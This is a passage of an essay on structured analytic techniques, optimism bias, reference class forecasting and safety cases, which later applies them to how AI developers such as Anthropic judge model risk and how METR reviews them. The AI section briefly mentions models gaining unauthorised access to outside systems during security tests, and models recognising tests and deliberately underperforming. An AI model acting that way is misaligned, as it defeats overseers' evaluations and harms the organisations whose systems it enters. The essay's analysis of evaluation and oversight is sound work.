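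The larger agency had mostly not tested the techniques, which weakens the case for copying it. Heuer, the techniques' best-known advocate, saw little need for testing. In 2010, when members of an association of intelligence teachers suggested testing ACH experimentally, he asked whether common sense wasn't enough. He wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any test that didn't reproduce exactly how the agencies use the method, and "stick with my common sense judgment". Agencies use ACH in different ways, so it is hard to see how any experiment could have met that condition.

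Training also helps agencies convince Congress that their analysis has become more rigorous, as they had to do after the intelligence failures over Iraq and the passage of the 2004 Act. Measuring whether judgements have become more accurate takes years, and the results may be embarrassing. But an agency can immediately report how many analysts have completed a course, even if they never use what they learned.

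These pressures encourage ritual use, in which people complete and record a procedure that has no real chance of changing the judgement or the decision. RAND's reviewers found a possible example in the National Intelligence Council's papers, many of which opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. An author can write such a list in ten minutes without changing the judgement.

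Nobody knows how common ritual use is. When RAND asked in 2014, most agencies didn't systematically track how often their analysts used the techniques, so they probably didn't know how often a technique changed an analyst's mind. The analysts in Coulthart's survey who never used the techniques are not examples of ritual use.

An agency could roughly test whether an exercise changes analysts' judgements by having them record their probabilities before and after it. If the probabilities hardly changed across several hundred cases, the exercise would be having little effect on judgements, although it might still improve how analysts explain them. If the probabilities did change, the agency would still have to check whether they had become more accurate.

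### Judging analysts by their process or their results

Whether analysts use a technique merely as a ritual depends partly on what they are held accountable for. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) distinguishes process accountability, where managers judge analysts by how they reach conclusions, from outcome accountability, where managers judge them by whether those conclusions are right. American standards at the time mostly concerned process. In 2007, ODNI listed eight standards, placing accuracy last and warning that it is sometimes difficult to establish.

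There are good reasons to judge analysts by their process rather than by whether their forecasts come true. An analyst who gives an event a 20% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens. A warning of an attack may look wrong because the government acted on it and prevented the attack. And analysts who fear punishment for errors may all make the same cautious forecast, because they expect that they can't all be fired.

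People also find ways to manipulate results. When the food company Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. This made growth look steady but cost the company money. Intelligence managers could similarly raise their accuracy scores by adding easy questions, or by counting wrong forecasts as right but early.

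The argument for judging analysts by their results is that process rules are just as easy to abuse. Tetlock and Mellers warn that these rules can turn into "bureaucratic rituals", in which colleagues approve each other's work and analysts focus on looking rigorous. An analyst who dissents from a popular view may get poor marks for process from a manager who disagrees with her. If the agency also records how accurate its analysts' judgements are, she can later show that she was right.

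Blaming people for single failures doesn't have the same benefit. Suppose a team that warns about unstable governments is watching 100 stable and 100 unstable ones. At first it warns only when the evidence is strong, so it identifies 50 of the unstable governments and raises 16 false alarms. After being criticised for missing a coup, it starts to warn on weaker evidence, and it now identifies 84 but raises 50 false alarms. In the usual bell-curve model of such decisions, both results reflect the same skill at telling stable governments from unstable ones. The team has only traded missed warnings for false alarms, which critics will complain about next.

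Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, published the same year. They expect agencies that go through it to protect themselves with procedures that symbolise good values and achieve little else. A completed ACH table would serve that purpose well, because analysts can point to it after a failure as evidence that they followed the rules.

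They also point out that agencies could test whether their process standards work. Managers already rate analysts' reasoning, so an agency that recorded probabilities could check whether the highest-rated analysts are also the most accurate. Those analysts might not be, for example if managers give better ratings to people who share their opinions.

Tetlock and Mellers don't claim to know the best balance between process and results, and they recommend experiments with mixtures of the two. Some financial firms already combine them. Traders earn more when they are right, but a trader who makes a fortune by breaking the firm's risk limits can lose his job. An intelligence agency could similarly require a key assumptions check for its most important judgements and score its teams' forecasts over several years. One unlucky forecast would then do little damage to anyone's career, and a team that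 did the check only for show would gain nothing from it.

### The case for a written record

Some people defend the techniques on grounds other than accuracy. Kristian Gustafson teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University and has advised the British government. In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, he describes the techniques as thinking tools that are useful mainly because they make reasoning clearer and easier to defend. A military commander who can see an assessment's assumptions, gaps and rejected explanations can decide how far to rely on it, but has no way to check a persuasive story from an expert.

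Gustafson adds that a structured assessment leaves a record others can check after the events, as the UK Cabinet Office does in its formal reviews of intelligence products. If an assessment was wrong, reviewers may be able to find the assumption that failed. He also values standard terms for probability, because commanders often read more certainty into a report than its writers intended.

These are real benefits, and experiments that measure only accuracy would not detect them. But a record is useful only if it shows how the analysts reached their view. In the trial with 50 British analysts, some ACH users' conclusions contradicted their own tables, so those tables would have misled a reader about the reasoning. An agency can also adopt standard terms for probability in ordinary reports, without using structured techniques.

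To learn from its records, an organisation must also compare them with what happened. In the SANS survey, 83% of respondents said their work on threats had improved their organisation's security, but only 36% of organisations measured how effective that work was.

Gustafson still claims some gain in accuracy. He writes that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement, which can only be true if they make some serious errors rarer. He suggests that structured analysis may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when French and German analysts did not, and that a lack of structure may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. He could be right about both, but the American and British agencies also had unusually good secret information about Russia's plans, and two cases chosen after the event aren't enough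 to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the information.

If the record is the main benefit, an agency may not need a full technique to get it. Analysts could add a page to an ordinary report, listing their probability estimate, the evidence and assumptions it depends on, and what would change their minds. Nobody appears to have tested whether commanders or later reviewers learn more from a completed ACH table than from a page like that.

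## Whether formal procedures reduce optimism bias

Almost none of the participants in the ACH experiments had a stake in the answers to questions such as which tribe a captured man belonged to or why a gun turret had exploded. People who judge their own projects usually care a great deal about the answer, and they tend to err in the direction they would like. This is optimism bias, the systematic tendency to judge good outcomes more likely, or bad ones less likely, than they are.

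Optimism bias always pushes a judgement towards the good outcome, whereas confirmation bias and order effects can push it either way, depending on what someone believed or read first. A planner may weigh the evidence fairly and still be too optimistic, because all her evidence is about her own plan. Researchers have to compare many judgements with what happened to detect the bias. The ACH trials didn't test for optimism bias, so they don't show whether ACH would make a planner less optimistic.

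### Four sources of optimism

Optimistic forecasts don't all come from bad reasoning, so a reasoning procedure can help with only some of them.

Planners often neglect how similar projects turned out. They go through the steps of their own plan, find each one manageable, and add up the times or costs. Psychologists call this the inside view. Someone who takes the outside view starts with a comparison class of past projects, as forecasters learned to do in the probability course. A procedure can easily help by requiring planners to look up those projects' results.

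People also believe things because they want them to be true. A procedure may reduce this wishful thinking if it makes evidence harder to misread. But someone who wants a certain answer can manipulate the procedure, for example by adding rows to an ACH table until it supports the hypothesis they favour.

Selection can produce optimism even when nobody reasons badly. Suppose ten equally competent engineers estimate the cost of a project that will cost £100 million, and their errors have a spread of £20 million and are as often too high as too low. If the sponsor puts the engineer with the lowest estimate in charge, that estimate will be about £69 million on average. Asking the engineer to consider the opposite may not help much, since the low figure came from bad luck and the sponsor's choice. Governments introduce the same bias when they fund whichever projects look cheapest. In 2013 the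 transport economists Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued that selection could produce cost overruns without any deception.

Finally, a sponsor who knows that an honest estimate would end the project may deliberately give a lower one. No reasoning procedure can correct this, because the sponsor already knows the estimate is too low. Someone else has to check the figure, or the sponsor has to face a penalty when it proves false.

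### The planning fallacy

People commit the planning fallacy when they expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Those who finished had predicted an average of 34 days and took an average of 55. The researchers also asked for a date that assumed everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half the students finished even by then.

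In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of these thoughts concerned their plans, 7% their past experience, and 3% possible problems. Most could remember a project they had finished late, but they attributed the delay to causes that were temporary or specific to that project.

Buehler and his colleagues then tested a remedy on 123 students who had to complete a one-hour computer assignment within one or two weeks. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Others did the same, but also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen.

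| | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled it and linked it to this assignment | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling past experience made no significant difference. Linking past experience to the current assignment removed the bias, but the typical prediction was as far from the truth as before, because students now overestimated the time about as often as they underestimated it. This is no improvement for one student with one assignment, but it is valuable to an organisation budgeting for a hundred projects, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the total, whereas consistent underestimates add up.

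The students' predictions would have been less accurate if they had relied only on their past experience. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but finished this assignment several days early. In a further experiment, observers predicting when someone else would finish made more use of that person's past and overestimated the time. An outsider can therefore correct a planner's optimism, but may be too pessimistic.

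### How much optimism is wishful thinking

The case for a general optimism bias long rested on a different kind of study, in which people compared their own risk of misfortunes such as illness or divorce with the average person's. Most groups rated their own risk as lower. Since a whole group can't be below its own average, researchers concluded that people were unrealistically optimistic.

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed that a group of unbiased people can appear optimistic. Suppose 5% of people carry a gene that always causes a disease, nobody else gets it, and everyone knows whether they carry it. They are asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 95% without the gene might answer −1 and the carriers +3. The average answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism, although everyone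 is right. Because the scale stops at +3, the few people at very high risk can't balance the many at slightly reduced risk.

In a 2013 reply, James Shepperd and three colleagues, including Neil Weinstein, who had started this line of research, argued that the criticism mainly concerns studies that compare a group's answers with its own average. It matters much less when researchers can compare a prediction with an outcome. That seems right, and Buehler and his colleagues knew when the students finished, so the evidence for the planning fallacy still holds. But the critics also questioned whether wishes cause the optimism. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues looked for a bias caused by motivation and found no evidence of one.

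Other researchers did find wishful thinking when the threat was immediate. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people tried to identify patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the patterns that threatened them, especially ambiguous ones. They showed no such bias when a pattern could win them money, so the bias seems to come more from anxiety than from hope.

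Higher pay for correct answers reduced the bias only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. Rewarding accurate forecasts may therefore help an organisation little if its staff have no way of finding out more. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports experimental evidence that paying people for accurate predictions lessens the planning fallacy, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. A company that offers a bonus for early completion may therefore get more optimistic schedules. Checking predictions without paying for accuracy may not be enough either, since Buehler and his colleagues found just as much optimism in students who knew that someone would compare their predictions with the results.

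### Reference class forecasting step by step

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who named the planning fallacy, proposed the idea in 1979, and the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed it for large construction projects. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg describes its first practical use, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The forecaster takes three steps:

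1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Calculate how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate, and put the results in order.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the new estimate by the matching percentage.

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects collected the results of 355 rail projects for *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). Half overran by 19% or less, and 80% by 60% or less. If a team estimates that a new railway will cost £500 million, a sponsor who accepts an even chance of an overrun should therefore budget £595 million, and one who accepts only a one-in-five chance should budget £800 million. The average overrun was 30%, higher than the median because some projects overran by far more than most. A government that builds many railways should add about 30% to each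 estimate, making £650 million here, to get its total budget right.

The percentages apply to a cost estimate with no allowance for risk. If the team's £500 million estimate already includes a reserve for surprises, the team has to subtract that reserve before applying a percentage, or it will count the same risk twice.

The forecaster never asks why earlier projects overran, so the correction can cover neglect of past outcomes, wishful thinking, selection and deliberate understatement, as long as the new estimate is about as optimistic as the old ones were. The uplift will be too large if the new team has been unusually careful, and too small if the team expects it and lowers its estimate in advance. For example, a sponsor who knows the uplift is 30% and wants the adjusted figure to stay at £100 million can submit an estimate of about £77 million. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli,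 Davis and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that warn of this.

Flyvbjerg himself thought the method had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman thought it had potential even there, provided that an independent body carried out the check. Independence matters because a sponsor willing to falsify an estimate can also choose a favourable reference class.

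### How projects that used it turned out

In 2003 the British Treasury required government departments to adjust for optimism bias in large projects, and in 2004 the transport department adopted uplifts to cost estimates that Flyvbjerg had calculated. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 British transport projects approved after the change with a Treasury review of 50 earlier public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

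The forecasts improved, which is all the method is designed to achieve, but this doesn't mean that the projects became cheaper. If a project costs £138 million, raising its budget from £100 million to £131 million cuts the overrun from 38% to 5%, although the government spends just as much. It may even spend more, since managers tend to use a reserve if they have one.

Even that improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The earlier projects varied in type, but 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which usually overrun less than railways or buildings. Park also excluded cancelled projects, which may have been among the worst, and cost increases during planning.

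Park's comparison with 68 American projects, whose planners simulated costs without using a reference class, is more informative. British planners aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did so. American planners aimed for 70% and achieved 53%. The British forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, while the American ones were overconfident. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of caution, the difference in average overruns was about 12 percentage points, much less than the 33-point fall in Britain. The two countries also differ in other ways, so the method may not account for all 12 points.

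As in the experiment with the computer assignment, the correction removed most of the average error, but individual forecasts were still poor. The British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over it.

Other evaluations are mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, and most of the comparisons in them favour the method over conventional estimates. However, many researchers applied it in hindsight to finished projects, whose sponsors had no chance to manipulate it. For 420 Turkish public buildings, the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but statistical models did better afterwards. Icelandic road planners had little reason to adopt it because their forecasts were already fairly accurate.

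In *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, Themsen (2019) followed a Danish railway signalling programme with a budget of 23.6 billion kroner, which missed its objectives although its planners had used reference class forecasting. Themsen concludes that the method doesn't make estimates more accurate, because everyone involved in producing an estimate has biases and interests. One failure can't establish that, since even a perfectly calibrated budget with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five. But people still choose the reference class, the starting estimate and the level of risk, and their biases can affect those choices.

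Planners can also ignore the result. According to a post on the LSE's blog about HS2, a high-speed railway in England, its appraisers treated the costs at each stage as better understood than they could have been, and so applied the official adjustments inconsistently. The post adds that policymakers can anchor on the unadjusted figure and dislike moving far from it.

Some critics reject the diagnosis. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui think the debate has put too much weight on delusion and deception, and they stress changes to a project's scope after the first estimate. If a town asks for a bridge and later adds a tunnel, the first estimate may have been right for the bridge. But if such additions are common, a forecast of the final bill should still allow for them. Scope changes are therefore a better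 argument against accusing planners of bias than against using past results.

A more serious objection is that the method may not lead to better decisions. Glenn Jenkins and his colleagues worked out what would have happened if the World Bank had applied it to 57 hydroelectric projects. The Bank would have avoided some projects that lost money, but it would also have rejected others whose benefits exceeded their costs, and the overall economic results would not have improved. A uniform uplift makes every project look worse, but identifying the bad ones also requires evidence about each project.

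### When no good reference class exists

The forecast can depend heavily on which projects are in the reference class. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) used 46 rail projects and found a median overrun of 40%. Oxford Global Projects used 355 in 2020 and found a median of 19%. The 80th percentile hardly changed, from 57% to 60%. Railways are one of the best-documented kinds of project, yet a planner who wanted an even chance of staying within budget would have got very different advice in those two years.

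A narrow class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar projects enough to be useful. If there are fewer, planners can widen the class by using a different kind of similarity. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, for example, so one group of researchers proposed using other projects of comparable novelty and complexity.

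Planners can also divide a new project into familiar parts. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) recommends adding 30% to a rail scheme and 42% to an IT system at the final stage of approval. A scheme with £400 million of track and £100 million of software would then be estimated to cost £662 million (£520 million plus £142 million). This estimate doesn't allow for the difficulty of making the parts work together, and the department accepts that a particularly novel scheme may need more than the standard uplift.

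Another approach is to start with the base rate for a rough reference class and update it with Bayes' rule. If 30% of broadly similar ventures fail, and this one has passed a test that successful ventures pass twice as often as failing ones, its chance of failure falls to about 18%. Robert Bordley found in simulations that combining a reference class with a model of the particular project gave smaller errors than using either alone.

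All of these methods require a judgement about which past projects are similar, and optimism can bias that judgement. A planner who wants a low figure can find reasons why the projects that failed were different from the current one. It helps if someone with no stake in the project chooses the reference class before seeing the results, and if the team reports the forecast from each of two or three plausible classes. When those forecasts differ widely, the overall forecast should be a wide range.

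Past projects are least useful for estimating the risk of disasters that haven't happened yet. If 30 similar systems have all run safely, the observed failure rate is zero, but 30 systems that each had a 10% chance of failing would all run safely about 4% of the time. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of nearly 10%. It is even weaker evidence if the new system is more powerful than the earlier ones or works differently.

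### Why averaging doesn't remove a shared bias

An organisation without a reference class may resort to averaging the estimates of more of its own staff. Averaging reduced the errors of the 50 British analysts, but it does not remove a bias that the estimators share.

Suppose each judge has the same bias, b, and an additional independent error with a spread of s. For the average of n judges' answers:

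typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

For probabilities, it is convenient to measure these errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A change of 1 in log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7. If b and s are both 1, the results are as follows:

| Judges | Typical error when they share the bias | Typical error without a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 0.50 |
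| 25 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

One unbiased judge is slightly more accurate than 25 who share the bias.

If the true risk of an accident is 10%, judges who understate it by 1 in log-odds will report about 4% on average. About two in three panels of 25 such judges would give an answer between 3.2% and 4.8%. A manager who saw several panels agree so closely might take this as strong confirmation, although all of them had understated the risk by more than half.

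Some other remedies would make optimism bias worse. Squaring the odds, for example, can correct a team's habitual caution, but it would lower a 4% estimate to less than 0.2%. A premortem would probably raise the estimate, but nobody could tell whether it had raised it enough.

An organisation with records of past forecasts and outcomes can use them to correct new estimates. If earlier risk estimates were too low by 1 in log-odds, multiplying the new odds by 2.7 corrects an estimate of 4% to 10%. An organisation without such records can change who makes the judgement. If it replaces half of 24 judges who share this bias with equally skilled people who don't, the average bias falls from 1 to 0.5 and the typical error from 1.02 to 0.54. The replacements need to be free of the same hopes and incentives, so another 12 people from the same project wouldn't be suitable.

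## Using such procedures for AI developers' risk judgements

AI developers rely mainly on the people who build and sell their models to judge how dangerous those models are. If those people share an optimism bias, which isn't clear, averaging their estimates won't remove it.

### Whether developers are too optimistic

Developers have strong reasons to want reassuring answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). A long delay to a new model would be expensive for such a company. People who think the work is reckless are also less likely to take a job there, so the staff could be more optimistic than outsiders even if each employee reasons well.

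Many outsiders disagree with Anthropic. The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, released a statement about the risks the company takes. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. But people who sign a protest aren't a random sample of experts, and a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong.

Working closely with AI doesn't always make people less worried about it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term political questions, was 0.38%. Not all the specialists worked for AI companies, and nobody can score either forecast yet.

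Showing that developers' risk judgements are biased requires predictions that can be scored, and developers have published few of these about risk. Their best-known forecasts are about AI progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. His prediction is hard to score because he didn't say whose code he meant.

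Optimism about what AI can do is also different from optimism about its safety. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24% but took 19% longer with them. Employees who overrate AI in this way would tend to overestimate any danger that depends on how capable it is.

The most detailed evidence on a developer's own risk judgement is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model was too good for most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software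 around it.

The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so even if all of them had chosen it, the result would have been compatible with a risk of 40%. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to help rule the capability in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic didn't contact anyone who had given a low answer, so this procedure could correct only mistakes that made answers too high. In its original review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

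All these flaws made the result look more reassuring, as we would expect from optimism bias. Anthropic still seems to have reached the right conclusion, though on inadequate evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and months of public use also indicated this.

The two organisations disagreed more over later models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, so this disagreement isn't proof of bias. Other researchers can't settle it because Anthropic, to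 avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### What developers already write down

Some developers already use parts of the structured techniques under other names. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report's writers have to investigate the case that a model is dangerous, explain why they think its benefits justify its risks, and review what changed since the last report. At least 200 employees can read the full version, which gives people who really disagree a chance to object.

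Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 divides its argument about misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong, which many analysts would assume without saying so. The report also lists four ways Anthropic might be mistaken. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow. This is close to a key assumptions check, which Anthropic carried out on its own assumptions. The report also includes a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

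Many of the claims use verbal probabilities such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". On ODNI's scale, "very unlikely" means a 5 to 20% chance, which would be alarming for a catastrophe. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would work 75% of the time. Another reads them as 5% and 60%. The first reader calculates a risk of 0.25% and the second a risk of 2%, eight times as high.

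Other companies have similar procedures. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, employees report on a model's capabilities and safeguards to an internal advisory group, which makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels.

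In each case the developer makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and a separate trust. A report needs their approval only if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

Outside review is becoming more thorough. Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with reviews by its own staff and by METR. For a review in October 2026, METR's staff worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes call that review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The same month,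 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team the kind of access its employees have. It also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate.

Outside auditors may soon be standard. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised independent audits and internal controls in an agreement with the White House in September 2026. The agreement kept the American approach one of self-regulation, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies accepted dates, which a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported:

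| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce how it will introduce internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The promises are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the auditor then finds nothing or never carries out an audit.

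### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear industry began writing them in the 1950s, and British regulators later required them for offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Anthropic's numbered claims have much the same form.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued against relying on safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In *NYTimes*, a 2014 discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, she added that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as authors. She preferred detailed rules based on past experience. In the same discussion, she claimed that people who follow a required process aren't subject to the bias, because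 they don't choose which information to give the regulator.

Following a set procedure does not always prevent bias. The participants in the Iowa experiment followed the steps of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and still gave more weight to evidence that supported their own view. A fixed test with a fixed pass mark leaves less room for bias, but bias can still affect the choice of test. AI developers also have much less past experience to base rules on than aircraft makers do.

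Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety regime as a regulator, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted that confirmation bias is a problem, but said this is why regulators in Britain and Australia challenge each case rigorously. He also found no support for Leveson's statement that industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates. His reply is a reasonable defence of safety cases where there is a strong regulator. American AI developers don't have such a regulator, and an auditor whom the developer hires and can replace is in a weaker position than one.

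*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good safety case must also examine why a system might be unsafe. This is sensible, but it resembles asking analysts to consider the opposite, and the people writing a case may do it half-heartedly. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a case free of confirmation bias.

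Neither side has much evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, found that the evidence consisted mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. The effect is hard to measure because disasters are rare and it is hard to tell when a safety case has prevented one.

### The Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the crash and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

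The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence team between 2001 and 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, careful work would have identified the danger and prevented the crash. But BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the case without reading BAE's reports.

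Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who assumed this treated the safety case as paperwork.

A key assumptions check could have shown that this belief was weak. Engineers had added equipment for refuelling in mid-air in about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had begun to fly them more. A hot-air duct had also burst on another Nimrod in 2004. The clean record therefore came partly from years when the aircraft were younger and did easier work. However, people who all believed the aircraft was safe might have marked the assumption "solid".

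AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a model's safe record with one kind of customer as evidence about a use where the model has more access and less supervision.

In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to keep them short and rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who fly and repair an aircraft to help write its case. Nobody had consulted the Nimrod's crews and engineers, few of whom knew that a safety case existed. AI developers who hire auditors should likewise have the engineers who run a model every day write its case, and have the auditors challenge it.

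### Would the techniques help developers?

A written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to attack. METR could identify the flaws in the February survey because Anthropic had said how much its conclusion depended on the survey and had shared the questions. If Anthropic had announced only that its experts considered the model safe, METR would have had little to criticise.

Developers can also investigate their doubts much more easily than intelligence analysts can. An analyst who questioned the assumptions about Iraq in 2002 couldn't inspect Iraqi factories, whereas a developer who doubts a test can change it and rerun it the same week. For developers, a challenge exercise may therefore produce new evidence even if it doesn't improve anyone's reasoning.

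Preparing for an outside reviewer can have the same effect. After searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later explained that the search had missed a set of records, which employees discovered in August while collecting material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. Finding only three incidents could have meant either that there were no others or, as it turned out, that the search was incomplete.

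There is still a strong case against relying on the techniques. ACH didn't make people's probabilities more accurate in trials, and like-minded groups who used it became more biased. Employees of one company may be like-minded too, because they have similar training and information and often own shares in the business. The exercises also take time that employees could spend on testing. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe.

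The hardest problem is finding outcomes to check risk estimates against. Disasters are rare, so even a long run of safe releases is weak evidence about whether a company's estimates are too low, and nobody should wait for a disaster to find out. Developers therefore need to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as whether an outside team will find a way around a safeguard within 30 days.

### Working through a release decision

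Suppose a company plans to offer a new model on its website and wants to know whether customers could use it to break into corporate networks. In the company's own test, the model failed 48 of 50 break-in tasks.

Before anyone discusses this result, three employees and two outsiders each write down probabilities for two questions:

- If we release the model, will outside researchers show within 90 days that it can break into a standard practice network without human help?
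- Will specialists with better tools get the model to complete more than 10 of the 50 tasks in the next two weeks?

On the first question, the employees answer 3%, 4% and 5%, and the outsiders answer 15% and 23%. The overall average is 10%, but the company should report the two groups' averages, 4% and 19%, because the overall average alone would hide the disagreement.

The group then lists rival explanations for the low test score. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools, faulty software may have made some tasks impossible, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The less likely a capable model would be to score this badly, the more reassuring the result should be.

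Say the group thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance that the model was capable, and that an incapable model would score this badly 95% of the time. If a capable model would do so only 5% of the time, the probability that this model is capable falls to

(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.022, or about 2%.

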